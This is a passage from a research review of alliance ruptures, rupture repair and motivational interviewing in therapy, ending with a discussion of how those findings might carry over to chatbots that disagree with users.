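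The 2011 review also shows why the comparison group matters. Safran and colleagues found an effect of r = 0.65 when they measured only how much trained therapists' patients improved from the beginning to the end of therapy. When they compared trained therapists with a control group, the effect was r = 0.15, so most of that improvement would presumably have happened anyway.

In the later meta-analysis, training seemed to help more when therapy was brief, when the training was closer to cognitive behavioural therapy than to psychodynamic therapy, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. The last finding is awkward because researchers have studied the method mostly with patients who have personality disorders.

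### Who stays in therapy

The evidence that attention to ruptures keeps people in therapy comes largely from one trial in New York. Muran, Safran and their colleagues randomly assigned 128 patients with personality disorders to one of three therapies, each planned for 30 weekly sessions. One was brief relational therapy, which Muran and Safran had developed. Its therapists watch for ruptures and discuss them with the patient as they happen. The other two were cognitive behavioural therapy and short-term dynamic therapy, in which the therapist interprets recurring conflicts in the patient's relationships.

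Muran, Safran and colleagues (2009), in *The Relationship of Early Alliance Ruptures and Their Resolution to Process*, give the drop-out figures together with how often people reported ruptures in the first six sessions:

| Therapy | Patients who dropped out | Sessions with a rupture, according to patients | Sessions with a rupture, according to therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief relational | 8 of 41 (20%) | 39% | 61% |
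| Cognitive behavioural | 17 of 46 (37%) | 25% | 28% |
| Short-term dynamic | 19 of 41 (46%) | 47% | 86% |

The difference in dropout was statistically significant only between brief relational and dynamic therapy. Still, patients in brief relational therapy reported more ruptures than those in cognitive behavioural therapy and fewer of them left, so a lack of friction does not explain why they stayed.

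Among the patients who finished, the three therapies worked about equally well. This comparison is hard to interpret because it includes 33 patients from brief relational therapy but only 22 from dynamic therapy. If some difficult patients stayed in brief relational therapy but would have left the others, their results may have lowered its average.

Two features of the trial could have distorted the drop-out figures. The researchers randomised patients but let therapists choose which therapy to practise, so those who chose brief relational therapy may have been better at keeping patients whatever method they used. The 128 patients also do not include 18 whom the researchers had identified as likely treatment failures, 13 from dynamic therapy and five from cognitive behavioural therapy. Leaving them out probably made those two therapies look better, so the real gap may have been wider.

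The researchers offered these at-risk patients a change of treatment. According to Safran and colleagues, those who agreed were randomly assigned to brief relational therapy or the other standard therapy, and those who got brief relational therapy were significantly more likely to stay. This is close to an ideal test because it randomized patients whose therapy was already in trouble. But it involved at most 18 patients, and because they switched to a whole new treatment, the result cannot be credited to repair alone.

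The 2009 analysis examined repair more directly. After each of the first six sessions, patients and therapists separately noted any tension or disagreement, how upset they had felt about it and how far they had resolved it by the end of the session. One patient in cognitive behavioural therapy wrote, "I felt she was preaching to me and not letting me discover things myself."

In this trial, patients who felt that their ruptures had been better resolved were less likely to drop out (r = −0.29). How upsetting the ruptures were had almost no link with dropping out. Among patients who finished, more upsetting ruptures went with less improvement in getting on with other people (r = −0.35), while resolution had no significant link with improvement of any kind. Muran and colleagues add that patients with more severe personality problems may have more ruptures, repair fewer of them and do worse for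 reasons unrelated to the ruptures or their repair.

### How patients come to leave

Weak alliances are also linked to dropout outside this trial. Bentham combined 25 studies in a doctoral thesis and found a medium-strength correlation. But the correlation does not show how someone goes from a strained session to not turning up.

Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues (2024), in *You can't really have a relationship with them*, followed one such case through recordings, questionnaires and interviews. Morgan was 17 and severely depressed, and distrusted mental health professionals from the start. She came to seven of 28 planned sessions of psychoanalytic therapy and stopped after 15 weeks without telling her therapist.

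Her questionnaires showed little sign of trouble. Six weeks in, she rated the alliance 61 out of 84, higher than her therapist's 50. By week 12, her depression score had fallen from 49 to 31, not far above the clinical threshold of 27. But observers who rated the recordings scored her withdrawal at 4.3 on a five-point scale, and she withdrew most prominently by hiding what she felt. Her therapist often asked for her thoughts and feelings, but seldom cleared up a misunderstanding or told her how he was experiencing the strain. A clinic that saw only her questionnaires might have assumed she left because she felt better. A year after the study began, her depression score was 54, higher than when she started.

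The researchers picked Morgan because she had dropped out, done badly and left a full set of recordings, so her case cannot show how common this is, but therapists describe similar experiences. For *The one that got away*, Kullgard, Börjesson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 Swedish psychotherapists about patients who had suddenly stopped coming. One recalled feeling that something had happened in an alliance that had been pretty good, and thinking the patient would not have said what was wrong even if asked. Others attributed the dropout to the patient's troubled personality. In an earlier survey by the same group, therapists rated the alliance as good in most of their therapies, even when patients left early. Nobody interviewed the patients, whose accounts might have differed.

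Attempts to repair ruptures don't guarantee that patients will stay in therapy. In the study of adolescents with borderline personality disorder that Schenk and colleagues describe, those who dropped out had more ruptures per session than those who finished, even though their therapists made just as many repair attempts per rupture. Another study they review suggests that how far a repair gets matters. It compared three adolescents who recovered with three who did not. The therapists of those who recovered more often got as far as negotiating and agreeing on a way forward, while the other therapists more often stopped at earlier steps, such as acknowledging the problem.

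### What alliance-focused training changes

Muran, Safran and Eubanks developed alliance-focused training, a course for therapists of any school, from the ideas behind brief relational therapy. *Alliance-Focused Training* (Eubanks, Muran and Safran, 2014) describes weekly group supervision that consists mainly of watching videos of difficult moments, role-play and mindfulness exercises. The training aims to help therapists notice a rupture, tolerate the feelings it brings up and talk about it without making it worse.

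In one supervision session, a trainee, Sam, plays a recording in which he suggests to a patient that she might be disappointed with therapy. She quickly says it is helpful. Sam had thought he was being neutral, but on the tape he sees that he pursed his lips when the subject came up and relaxed when she reassured him. The patient may have seen this too and given him the answer he wanted. Trainees can also be evasive with supervisors. One admitted that you can "hide a little bit" by not showing the tape of a really tough session.

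Muran, Safran and colleagues (2018) studied what the training changes in *The effect of alliance-focused training on a cognitive-behavioral therapy for personality disorders*, with 40 novice therapists and their 40 patients. All began with 30-session cognitive behavioural therapy. Some therapists joined the training after session 8 and the rest after session 16. Raters then coded how therapist and patient behaved in sessions from three periods (6 to 8, 14 to 16, and 22 to 24).

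The staggered start helps separate the effects of training from those of time. A therapist and patient may become more relaxed with each other by session 14 even without the training, but at that point only the first group has been trained. If only that group has changed, familiarity is a poor explanation, and it is even less plausible if the second group changes after its own training begins.

After the training, therapists became less controlling and critical, and more affirming and open about their own reactions. Patients became less dependent on the therapist's lead and more willing to say what they thought and felt. Schenk and colleagues also report a trend towards less avoidance and appeasement among patients, but it was not statistically significant. In the same study, patients who spoke up more had better outcomes, and those who appeased or blamed their therapists had worse ones.

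This is some of the better evidence that a helper can learn to be less controlling, and that the other person then speaks more frankly. But every therapist had received the training by session 16, so there was no untrained group at the end for testing whether the training helped more patients recover.

### A larger trial in depression

A German trial should provide such a comparison. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for 120 trainee therapists and 240 patients with depression at 17 training centres. Half the therapists get alliance-focused training and half get their centre's usual training. Doubling is a psychodrama technique in which, after a role-play, another person voices feelings that a player may have left unsaid.

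The design fixes several weaknesses of the New York trial. Therapists are randomly assigned to the training and patients are randomly assigned to therapists, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is in which group. The design also measures patient outcomes, whereas most earlier studies of therapist training measured only the therapists' skills.

Gumz and colleagues will compare depressive symptoms after 20 weeks, and then dropout. They treat the second test as depending on the first, so a difference in dropout will carry less weight if symptoms do not differ. Yet they consider the existing evidence more promising for dropout than for symptoms, and they acknowledge that one could argue for testing the two separately. They also worry that 20 weeks may be too soon, since therapists get only one supervision session for every four therapy sessions. Follow-ups continue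 for three years. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Is a repaired rupture better than none?

Some readers of this research go further and conclude that a relationship which ruptures and is repaired does more good than one which never ruptures. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a summary of the later meta-analysis for people who work in addiction treatment, calls this an "intriguing possibility". The idea is reasonable in theory, because a patient who expects anger or rejection for speaking up, and gets neither, may learn something they would not have learned in therapy without a rupture.

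But the studies did not compare repaired ruptures with smooth relationships. Safran and colleagues describe the comparison group in the later meta-analysis as patients with unrepaired ruptures, which would exclude patients who had no ruptures. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes it as patients with either unresolved ruptures or no ruptures, combined in one group.

The three studies in the 2011 meta-analysis compared patients whose alliance scores fell and then recovered with all the other patients. That comparison group mixed patients who were content throughout, patients who were lukewarm throughout and patients whose scores fell and stayed down. Patients with repaired ruptures could easily do better than the group's average without doing better than the contented patients.

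Patients who showed repair may also have been easier to treat. In the smallest of the three studies, according to Schenk and colleagues, patients with more severe personality problems at the start were less likely to show a fall and recovery. Those problems could make both repair and improvement less likely, even if repair had no effect. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* distinguishes differences that patients bring to therapy from changes that occur during it, and only those changes can be the therapist's doing.

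Better therapists may also explain the link between repair and outcome. A therapist who can calm an angry patient is probably also good at choosing tasks and knowing when to stop talking. The New York trial found no significant differences in outcome between therapists, but 70 therapists treated 128 patients, and one or two patients each is far too few to distinguish skill from chance.

Some of the relationships counted as free of ruptures probably had them. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* describes a patient, L., who reported no ruptures and whose alliance ratings were almost perfect after the third session. His therapist reported ruptures in each of the first three sessions and wrote that he kept going off topic. A study that relied on L.'s questionnaires would count him among the patients without ruptures. If that group includes enough patients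 like him, its outcomes will be worse than those of patients who really did get on with their therapists, and repaired ruptures will look better by comparison.

None of this gives therapists a reason to provoke a rupture in order to repair it, and the link that Babl and colleagues found between ruptures and worse outcomes is a reason not to. A fair test of the bolder claim would compare patients with repaired ruptures, unrepaired ruptures and no ruptures, using both observers and questionnaires to classify them. It would also follow each patient over time, as Muran and colleagues recommended in 2009, to see whether they do better after a repair than before it. This would control for most differences between patients and between therapists, though patients might still be repairing ruptures because they were already getting better.

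## Motivational interviewing: what confronting, advising and listening do

Rupture repair deals with a strain that has already appeared, whereas motivational interviewing is about how a helper talks before that point. Researchers have been able to study motivational interviewing more directly, by telling counsellors to argue with some clients and listen to others, then comparing how the clients responded.

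### One drinker, two conversations

In a hypothetical example, a roofer in his forties tells a counsellor that his wife thinks he drinks too much. He has five or six beers most evenings. He has noticed he sleeps badly, but the hour on the porch with a beer is the only time he has to himself all day.

The counsellor gives in to the righting reflex. "Six beers a night is a lot, and it's probably why you're not sleeping. You need to cut down." The roofer says he has never missed a day's work. The counsellor points out that being tired is dangerous for a man who works on ladders. "Everyone on my crew drinks more than I do," he answers, "and my father drank every night until he was 84." The roofer came in with one reason for drinking and one worry about it. He has now given three more reasons for drinking, and only the counsellor is still voicing concern.

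In another version, the counsellor begins with a reflection, a statement of what the client seems to mean: "That hour on the porch matters to you, and you've also noticed that you aren't sleeping." The roofer says he is awake at three most nights and up a ladder by seven. She asks what he would like his evenings to be like a year from now. He says he would keep the porch, but he'd like to get to his daughter's football on Saturday mornings without a headache. She asks if he wants to hear something about beer and waking at three that might be useful, and he says yes. She tells him that alcohol helps people fall asleep but tends to wake them later in the night as it wears off. When she asks what he makes of that, he says, "So it's the beer that's getting me up."

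In both conversations the roofer hears that beer is spoiling his sleep. In one he looks for exceptions, and in the other he works out whether it applies to him. A real roofer might have turned down the offer of information, and a counsellor who asks permission has to be ready for that.

### The techniques

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) teaches four core skills of motivational interviewing: open questions, affirmations, reflective listening and summaries.

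Reflective listening is the hardest. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, while a complex one guesses what the client left unsaid. If a client says she drinks because she is lonely, the counsellor picks the most likely meaning of "lonely" in her case and offers it as a statement, such as "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." Her reaction shows whether the guess was right, and if it wasn't, the counsellor tries another. The remark about the porch and the bad sleep was a double-sided reflection, a kind of complex reflection that states both sides of a client's mixed feelings.

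Reflecting a statement does not mean agreeing with it. SAMHSA also distinguishes affirmation from praise, and lists praise among the things that can get in the way of listening. Praise such as "I am proud of you" focuses on the counsellor's approval, while an affirmation names something the client did, such as going to meetings throughout a discouraging week. SAMHSA recommends two or more reflections for every open question, because a string of questions can stall the conversation.

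SAMHSA describes motivational interviewing as more directive than purely client-centred counselling, because the counsellor guides the conversation towards a goal for change. A counsellor who hears one reason for drinking and one for cutting down will ask to hear more about cutting down. This steering might count as manipulation if a chatbot did it.

### Why arguing could backfire

The proposed mechanism depends on ambivalence. SAMHSA points out that people who misuse alcohol or drugs often already know the risks, so mixed feelings hold them back more often than ignorance does. The roofer has reasons both for and against changing, so when the counsellor argues for change, he responds with the reasons against it.

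This matters because what he says may affect what he thinks. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* links the method to two older ideas in psychology. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their views and conduct conflict, and they change one to fit the other. Daryl Bem argued that people partly work out what they think by observing what they say and do. On either account, the man may leave more attached to his drinking if he has spent ten minutes defending it, and less attached if he has talked about his daughter's football.

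Another explanation is psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. *Behavior change*, a review article, describes how well-meant advice can seem like an attack on that freedom if the adviser overlooks a person's ambivalence. Psychologists also use "reactance" for a personality trait, because some people resist instructions far more readily than others.

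The two explanations differ for people who are not ambivalent. The man with the credit card had no mixed feelings about how interest works, so the chatbot could not provoke him into arguing a side he had been holding back. He might still show reactance if he took the correction as an order to change how he handled his money.

The account based on ambivalence needs evidence that a helper's style changes what people say, and that what people say changes what they later do. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

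### Switching confrontation on and off

Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, coded videotaped sessions of therapists working with parents, recording what the therapist did and how the client reacted immediately afterwards. Clients were more likely to be uncooperative after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along.

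On its own, this could mean that therapists start lecturing when a client is already being difficult. So Patterson and Forgatch ran an experiment in which therapists changed their behaviour on purpose. In this ABAB design, the therapist behaves one way for a while (A), switches to more teaching and confronting (B), then repeats both phases, so each client serves as their own comparison. Clients became less cooperative when the therapists switched to teaching and confronting. A client who is tired or in a bad mood might get more difficult as a session goes on, but is unlikely to get better and worse again in step with the therapist.

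The finding about confrontation is unsurprising, but the one about teaching is awkward for therapists who use behavioural methods, because they have to teach clients what to do. The paper's subtitle calls the result a paradox for them. However, Patterson and Forgatch measured only the immediate reaction, and a parent who resists a lesson at first may still use it later.

### The same news in two styles

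*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) reports a small trial that comes closest to testing the righting reflex on problem drinkers. It offered 42 people, 18 women and 24 men, a two-session "check-up" in which a counsellor assessed their drinking and told them how their results compared with other people's. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the check-up immediately in a confrontational style, immediately in a client-centred style, or after a wait.

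All the drinkers who had a check-up heard unwelcome facts about themselves, and only the counselling style differed. In the confrontational style, counsellors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and confronted resistance as it came up. In the client-centred style, they listened reflectively and drew out the clients' own concerns. The same counsellors used both styles, so the trial compared styles rather than counsellors.

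*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* reports that clients in the client-centred group produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. Clients were randomly assigned to a style, so the style probably caused the difference.

The effect on drinking is less clear. Drinkers who had the check-up immediately cut down significantly more than those who waited, and across the whole trial drinking fell by 57 per cent within six weeks and stayed down for a year. White and Miller report a reduction of 69 per cent with the client-centred style and 41 per cent with the confrontational one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With roughly 14 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real advantage for listening, or produced a gap of that size by chance.

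People often cite this trial for a different result. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan coded the tapes and found that the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65). The correlation is large, but the researchers did not randomise how much each client was confronted. Counsellors using the confrontational style were supposed to confront resistance, so clients who resisted more would have been confronted more. If the most resistant clients were also the least likely to stop drinking, the correlation would appear even if confronting did them no harm. Confronting was also the only therapist behaviour that predicted drinking, and testing several behaviours in a small sample tends to exaggerate the correlation for whichever one stands out.

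The trial therefore gives good evidence that arguing with drinkers makes them argue back, but only weak evidence that it makes them drink more. It also shows that people can hear unflattering facts about themselves and act on them, since both styles included such facts.

### Harsher confrontation

White and Miller review trials of much rougher treatment and conclude that four decades of research have not produced one in which confrontational counselling worked. In several, it seems to have done harm:

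- In Dallas, 137 older veterans went at random to one of two inpatient programmes. One had empathic staff who tried to build up the patients' self-esteem, and the other confronted them with past failures. A year later, the abstinence rate in the supportive programme was more than double that in the other.
- In Canada, 100 offenders received either the usual prison regime or an added eight weeks of confrontational group therapy. The therapy made no difference overall, but offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more often if they had been through it.
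- In one of several trials of "self-confrontation", hospital staff filmed patients while drunk and showed them the film when they were sober. Of those assigned to watch, 56 per cent dropped out, compared with 10 per cent of a control group.

Accuracy was not enough to keep most of the patients who saw the film from leaving. More than half left, even though nobody had exaggerated anything or called them names, and they had little ground for disputing what they saw.

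William Miller developed motivational interviewing, so he is not a neutral reviewer of its main rival. Many of the trials were small, and some of the programmes differed in much more than confrontation. The Dallas result could be due as much to the staff's empathy in one programme as to the harshness of the other. A hot seat or a film of oneself drunk is also far harsher than a polite sentence about credit-card interest, and these trials provide little evidence about where between them the harm begins.

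Some confrontations fail because people won't go through with them. In another trial that White and Miller describe, 130 people worried about a relative's drinking or drug use received one of three kinds of counselling. One prepared the family for a surprise meeting to confront the relative, another encouraged them to join Al-Anon, a fellowship for the families of drinkers, and the third taught them behavioural methods. Seventy per cent of the families prepared for a confrontation never held the meeting. In the first two groups combined, 21 per cent of the drinkers and drug users entered treatment, compared with 64 per cent in the behavioural group. The meetings that never took place may account for part of that gap.

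### What recorded sessions show

Most of the remaining evidence comes from coded recordings. Coders count how often a counsellor uses the methods that motivational interviewing recommends, such as reflections, open questions and affirmations, and those it discourages, such as confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice. They also count each client's change talk and sustain talk. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of them drinkers or drug users who had not been looking for treatment.

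| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recommended methods and change talk | 0.55 |
| Recommended methods and sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Discouraged methods and sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Discouraged methods and change talk | Not significant |
| Sustain talk and later drinking or other risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk and later risky behaviour | Almost zero |
| Change talk as a share of both kinds of talk, and later risky behaviour | −0.16 |

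Clients argued against change more when counselors confronted, warned or advised them, as the theory predicts. Clients who argued against change more did somewhat worse later, and this link was about as strong as the one between ruptures and worse outcomes.

Magill and colleagues call the discouraged methods harmful because they are associated with sustain talk, which is associated with worse outcomes. By that reasoning the recommended methods would be even more harmful, since their correlation with sustain talk is 0.40. A better reading is that clients have reasons both for and against changing, and a counsellor who listens hears both. Part of the correlation also comes from session length, which ranged from 15 minutes to two hours, because counsellors and clients both say more of everything in a longer session.

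Using shares instead of counts controls for session length. When a larger share of what the counsellor did followed the method, a larger share of what the client said favoured change, but the correlation was only 0.11. Multiplying this by the −0.16 in the table gives a correlation of about 0.02 in size, a rough estimate of how much the whole chain could explain, from the counsellor's methods through the client's words to the client's behaviour. Magill and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small and that more must be going on in these sessions than the theory describes.

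These recordings contain little evidence about bad counselling because the counsellors had been trained and monitored for clinical trials and hardly ever confronted anyone. The figure of 0.16 is therefore based on rare events.

The correlations also don't show who is influencing whom. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an analysis of 38 sessions, coded remark by remark. Change talk tended to come after the recommended methods, and sustain talk after the discouraged ones. But clients' change talk also made counsellors more likely to use the recommended methods in their next remark, since it is easier to listen well to someone who is moving towards change.

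*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020) used a coding manual that counts advice as a recommended method if the counsellor has asked permission. Other studies count the same advice against the counsellor if it is given without permission. The meta-analysis therefore does not show that asking permission makes advice work better, because the coders had classified advice with permission as the better practice before they listened to the sessions.

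### Why change talk predicts so little

Other researchers have found the same odd pattern, in which arguments against change predict worse outcomes but arguments for it predict nothing. Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, studied 50 men in Goa, India, who drank harmfully and saw counsellors with no previous experience in mental health care. Raters judged the counsellors' skill in the first session and counted the men's statements for and against change in the second. Interviewers asked about drinking three months after the men joined the trial. Men who argued less against change drank less later, but the amount of change talk did not predict later drinking.

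Men whose counsellors showed more general skill, such as empathy and warmth, argued less against change ("sustain talk") in the next session, and this accounted for part of their lower drinking. Because the counsellors' skill was measured a session earlier, the men's later sustain talk could not have reduced it. But men who were easier to help could have made it easier for their counsellors to show skill from the start. The analysis was exploratory and used a looser threshold for significance than usual.

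One reason for the asymmetry may be that counting gives the same weight to "I really ought to drink less" and "I'm pouring it out tonight". The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein rated how strongly clients in one trial expressed themselves. The strength of their expressed commitment predicted whether they stayed off drugs, especially if it grew during the session and was high near the end. The strength of their expressed desire, ability, reasons and need to change did not predict this directly. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise conclude from a preliminary meta-analysis that some kinds of change and sustain talk mean more than others.

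A person may also agree and still not act. Hogan and colleagues coded sessions with 62 adults taking HIV medication and used electronic pill caps to record when they opened the bottle. The recommended methods were again associated with more change talk and more sustain talk, but this time with a smaller share of change talk. Nothing the counsellor or client said was linked to whether the client took more doses on time the following week. Hogan and colleagues suggest that taking pills on schedule depends on more than motivation. Many clients were also already taking most of their doses, which left little room for improvement.

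### Can a skilled therapist be blunter?

One patient thanked Catherine Eubanks for finally criticising her, which suggests that a blunt remark may do less damage when it comes from someone the client trusts. *How does motivational interviewing work?* (Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson, 2005) found that therapists' interpersonal skill predicted how involved clients became in the session. A skilled therapist might therefore be able to confront a client without doing the usual damage.

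Magill and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether a therapist's skill makes confrontation safe. If it did, the discouraged methods should not go with sustain talk among highly empathic therapists, but they did, with a correlation of 0.14 across 17 samples. The correlation was 0.24 among less empathic therapists, but that figure comes from only two samples and is very uncertain. When the researchers sorted therapists by how well they kept to the collaborative spirit of the method, the correlation was higher among those who kept to it better. These comparisons don't show whether empathy softens a confrontation.

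Evidence on whether counsellors' empathy predicts client outcomes is mixed. Motivational interviewing began partly because of a trial in which Miller trained nine counsellors in a behavioural treatment for drinking and three supervisors ranked them by empathy. The ranking strongly predicted how much clients were drinking six months later (r = 0.82) and moderately predicted it after two years (r = 0.51). Magill and colleagues, however, found no significant link between rated empathy and outcome.

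Both results could be sound. With only nine counsellors, one very good or very bad one could produce a very strong correlation. Nearly all the therapists in the meta-analysis were rated "good" for empathy, which leaves too little variation to show what difference empathy makes. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the effect of empathy in ordinary clinics, where counsellors vary more.

### Clients who do better with direction

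Some people like a therapist to tell them what to do. *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) pooled 12 studies with 1,102 patients and found that those low in reactance did best with directive treatment, while highly reactant patients did best when the therapist directed less. A later meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, confirmed that less directive treatment suited highly reactant patients. The effect was large (d = 0.79, or a correlation of about 0.37), and larger than almost any effect in the research on recorded sessions.

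Karno and Longabaugh (2005), in *Less Directiveness by Therapists Improves Drinking Outcomes of Reactant Clients*, report the same pattern among 141 people in treatment for alcoholism. They measured reactance by rating videotapes of treatment sessions. This could blur the result, because a client who objects to an overbearing therapist may look on tape like someone who objects to everybody. A questionnaire filled in before therapy would avoid this problem, although people don't always judge their own reactance accurately.

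Helpers can find it hard to tell which clients respond well to direction. A client low in reactance may say "Yes, absolutely" to a direct instruction because it suits her, but a deferential client may say the same thing with no intention of following it. Directing less is the safer guess with a stranger, but it will be wrong for some clients.

### How well the whole method works

Trials of complete courses of motivational interviewing show whether people benefit, but not which part of the method helped. SAMHSA cites an analysis of more than 200 randomised trials that found the method effective for substance use disorders. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a 2026 paper on helping people stop smoking, sums up the reviews and meta-analyses on substance use as finding "small to moderate and variable effects".

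*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* lists trials with widely varying results. In three of them, clients who had a single session of motivational interviewing at the start of treatment for drink or drug problems were twice as likely to be fully abstinent three to six months later as clients who had the same treatment without it. In Project MATCH, an American trial with 1,726 clients, four sessions of a treatment based on the method worked about as well over three years as 12 sessions of either alternative. Other trials found no benefit for smoking, eating disorders or drug dependence, and in some large trials the method worked at some sites but not others, even though the sites followed the same protocol.

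Motivational interviewing is thus cheap and usually works at least as well as longer treatments. The trials do not show that it works better than another competent, friendly approach, and many competing treatments don't involve arguing either.

### A suicide helpline by text chat

Nearly all of this research studied spoken conversations. One exception is a trial by Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which tested whether training counsellors in motivational interviewing would help visitors to the crisis chat service of 113 Suicide Prevention in the Netherlands. On this service, a counsellor and an anonymous visitor type to each other, usually only once. Of the clinical settings, this one most resembles a conversation with a chatbot.

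The trial was not randomised. The researchers first collected data while 55 counsellors used the helpline's usual method, which has five phases: build rapport, clarify the visitor's story, set a goal, work on it and close the conversation. The counsellors then had about seven hours of motivational interviewing workshops, with optional coaching afterwards, and the researchers collected data again. In all, 756 visitors rated their suicidal thoughts and related feelings, such as hopelessness, on seven-point scales before and after their chats.

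Visitors felt better after the chat on every measure, whichever method the counsellor used. Their urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points on average with the usual method. The change with motivational interviewing differed by 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30), so an advantage of even a quarter of a point is unlikely. The comparison does not show how visitors would have felt without any chat. People who were pleased with the conversation may have been more willing to fill in the second questionnaire, which would make both methods look better than they were.

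The transcripts suggest why the training made no difference. About 93 per cent of the counsellors' coded responses were consistent with the method, well above the benchmark, and they asked plenty of open questions. They fell short on reflections, offering about one for every two questions, though Magill and colleagues found that this ratio hardly mattered. But the visitors did not respond as the theory predicts. Change talk made up less than half of what they said for or against change (the paper gives both 40 and 48 per cent), below the benchmark of 78 per cent.

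Janssen and colleagues offer several explanations. The training was short, and most counsellors probably went to no more than one or two coaching sessions. Typing is slow and counsellors are meant to build rapport first, so a chat of under an hour may end before they have properly begun to draw out reasons for change. People in a crisis may also need to say how bad things are before they can talk about anything else. Coders would count much of this as sustain talk, and a benchmark from ordinary treatment may be wrong for these people.

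Janssen and colleagues may also have missed a benefit because they measured how visitors felt when the chat ended and did not follow them up. Motivational interviewing aims to get people to act, and two earlier randomised trials found that it could motivate people at risk of suicide to seek treatment or use a safety plan. The trial would not have recorded anyone who went to a doctor the next day because of the chat.

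The null result does not contradict the experiments in which arguing made people resist, because the usual method was already supportive, and replacing one considerate style with another is a much smaller change than giving up confrontation. Only the visitors' side of the transcripts showed that anything had gone wrong. Janssen and colleagues point out that a widely used rating scale, which covers only what the counsellor says, would have shown the counsellors using the right techniques. A language model scored only on its own replies could also pass when the conversation had gone wrong.

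## Which lessons from therapy could apply to a chatbot

Nearly all the research on ruptures and motivational interviewing studied people talking to people. The argument for applying it to chatbots goes roughly like this:

1. Disagreement strains cooperation with a chatbot, as it does with a therapist.
2. The strain shows in what people say, so a system that receives only text can detect it.
3. A repair can change the manner of a challenge and leave its substance alone.
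4. A model could therefore learn to disagree, notice the strain and repair it without giving in.

### Does disagreement strain a conversation with a chatbot?

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) likens a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a rupture in therapy, on the grounds that some users come to treat the chatbot as a caregiver or therapist. This is an analogy, not a measured effect. It also concerns refusals, which leave the user without an answer, whereas a chatbot that disagrees still gives one.

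The evidence on factual disagreement is better, and it suggests that people can tolerate a good deal of disagreement. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI argued with American adults about a conspiracy theory they believed. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken its effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning.

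Announcing a debate did not make things worse, which suggests that disagreement alone does not do much damage. But these people had signed up for a short study, and only about 3 per cent of otherwise eligible participants failed to give a final rating, whereas an ordinary user can just close the window. A correction may also cause more strain when it settles a quarrel, as it did for the man with the credit card, whose girlfriend turned out to be right.

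### Can a chatbot see the strain?

For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot, each containing one or two rupture markers from the 3RS. They showed seven conversations to each of 22 mental health professionals and trainees, who chose the intended one of six categories 73 per cent of the time and the exact marker 56 per cent of the time.

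Many of the mistakes were confusions between withdrawal and confrontation. In one conversation the user was supposed to be defensive, but all seven experts who read it thought the user was disengaging. One expert pointed out that short answers are not a sign of a rupture in someone who always gives them. Another could not tell whether a user who called a fight "funny" was being sarcastic.

Strain is probably harder to detect in real conversations, because the researchers wrote these to contain it. An annoyed user may also leave without sending another message to interpret. A chatbot is therefore safer with responses that do little harm if it has misjudged the user's mood. "Is that what you wanted to know?" works whether the user is annoyed or satisfied, while "You seem upset with me" could irritate someone who was only typing quickly.

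### Can a repair leave the point standing?

Some therapists in the recorded sessions kept their point but put it better. A newer method, the empathetic refutational interview, teaches doctors to do this with patients who have doubts about vaccines. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns, affirms whatever is reasonable in them, explains why the misconception is wrong, and then gives the facts. For example, the doctor might tell a patient who distrusts drug companies that it is sensible to ask who profits, but that a particular rumour is false.

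*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 Romanian family doctors. Some learned empathetic refutational interviewing, some learned motivational interviewing, and a control group had no training. The doctors then talked to 334 patients hesitant about flu or HPV vaccines. Patients' willingness to be vaccinated rose by an average of 1.79 points with doctors trained in refutational interviewing, 1.26 with those trained in motivational interviewing and 0.43 with untrained doctors.

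The refutation patients had been less willing at the start, which left them more room to improve. After Fasce and colleagues adjusted for this and for patients sharing a doctor, the refutation patients were still significantly more willing than the control group, but the advantage of motivational interviewing was no longer significant. Neither method significantly changed general attitudes to vaccines. However, a larger share of the motivational interviewing patients booked an appointment. The trial suggests that doctors can correct patients outright without putting them off, but it doesn't show which method is better.

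However, *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of studies that examine therapy conversations line by line, describes failed repairs in which therapists kept to a view that differed from the client's. They used phrases such as "yeah of course of course. but…", and the strain got worse. The reply recommended for the man with the credit card is uncomfortably similar, since it granted that he had reason to think so and then repeated that the bank charges interest.

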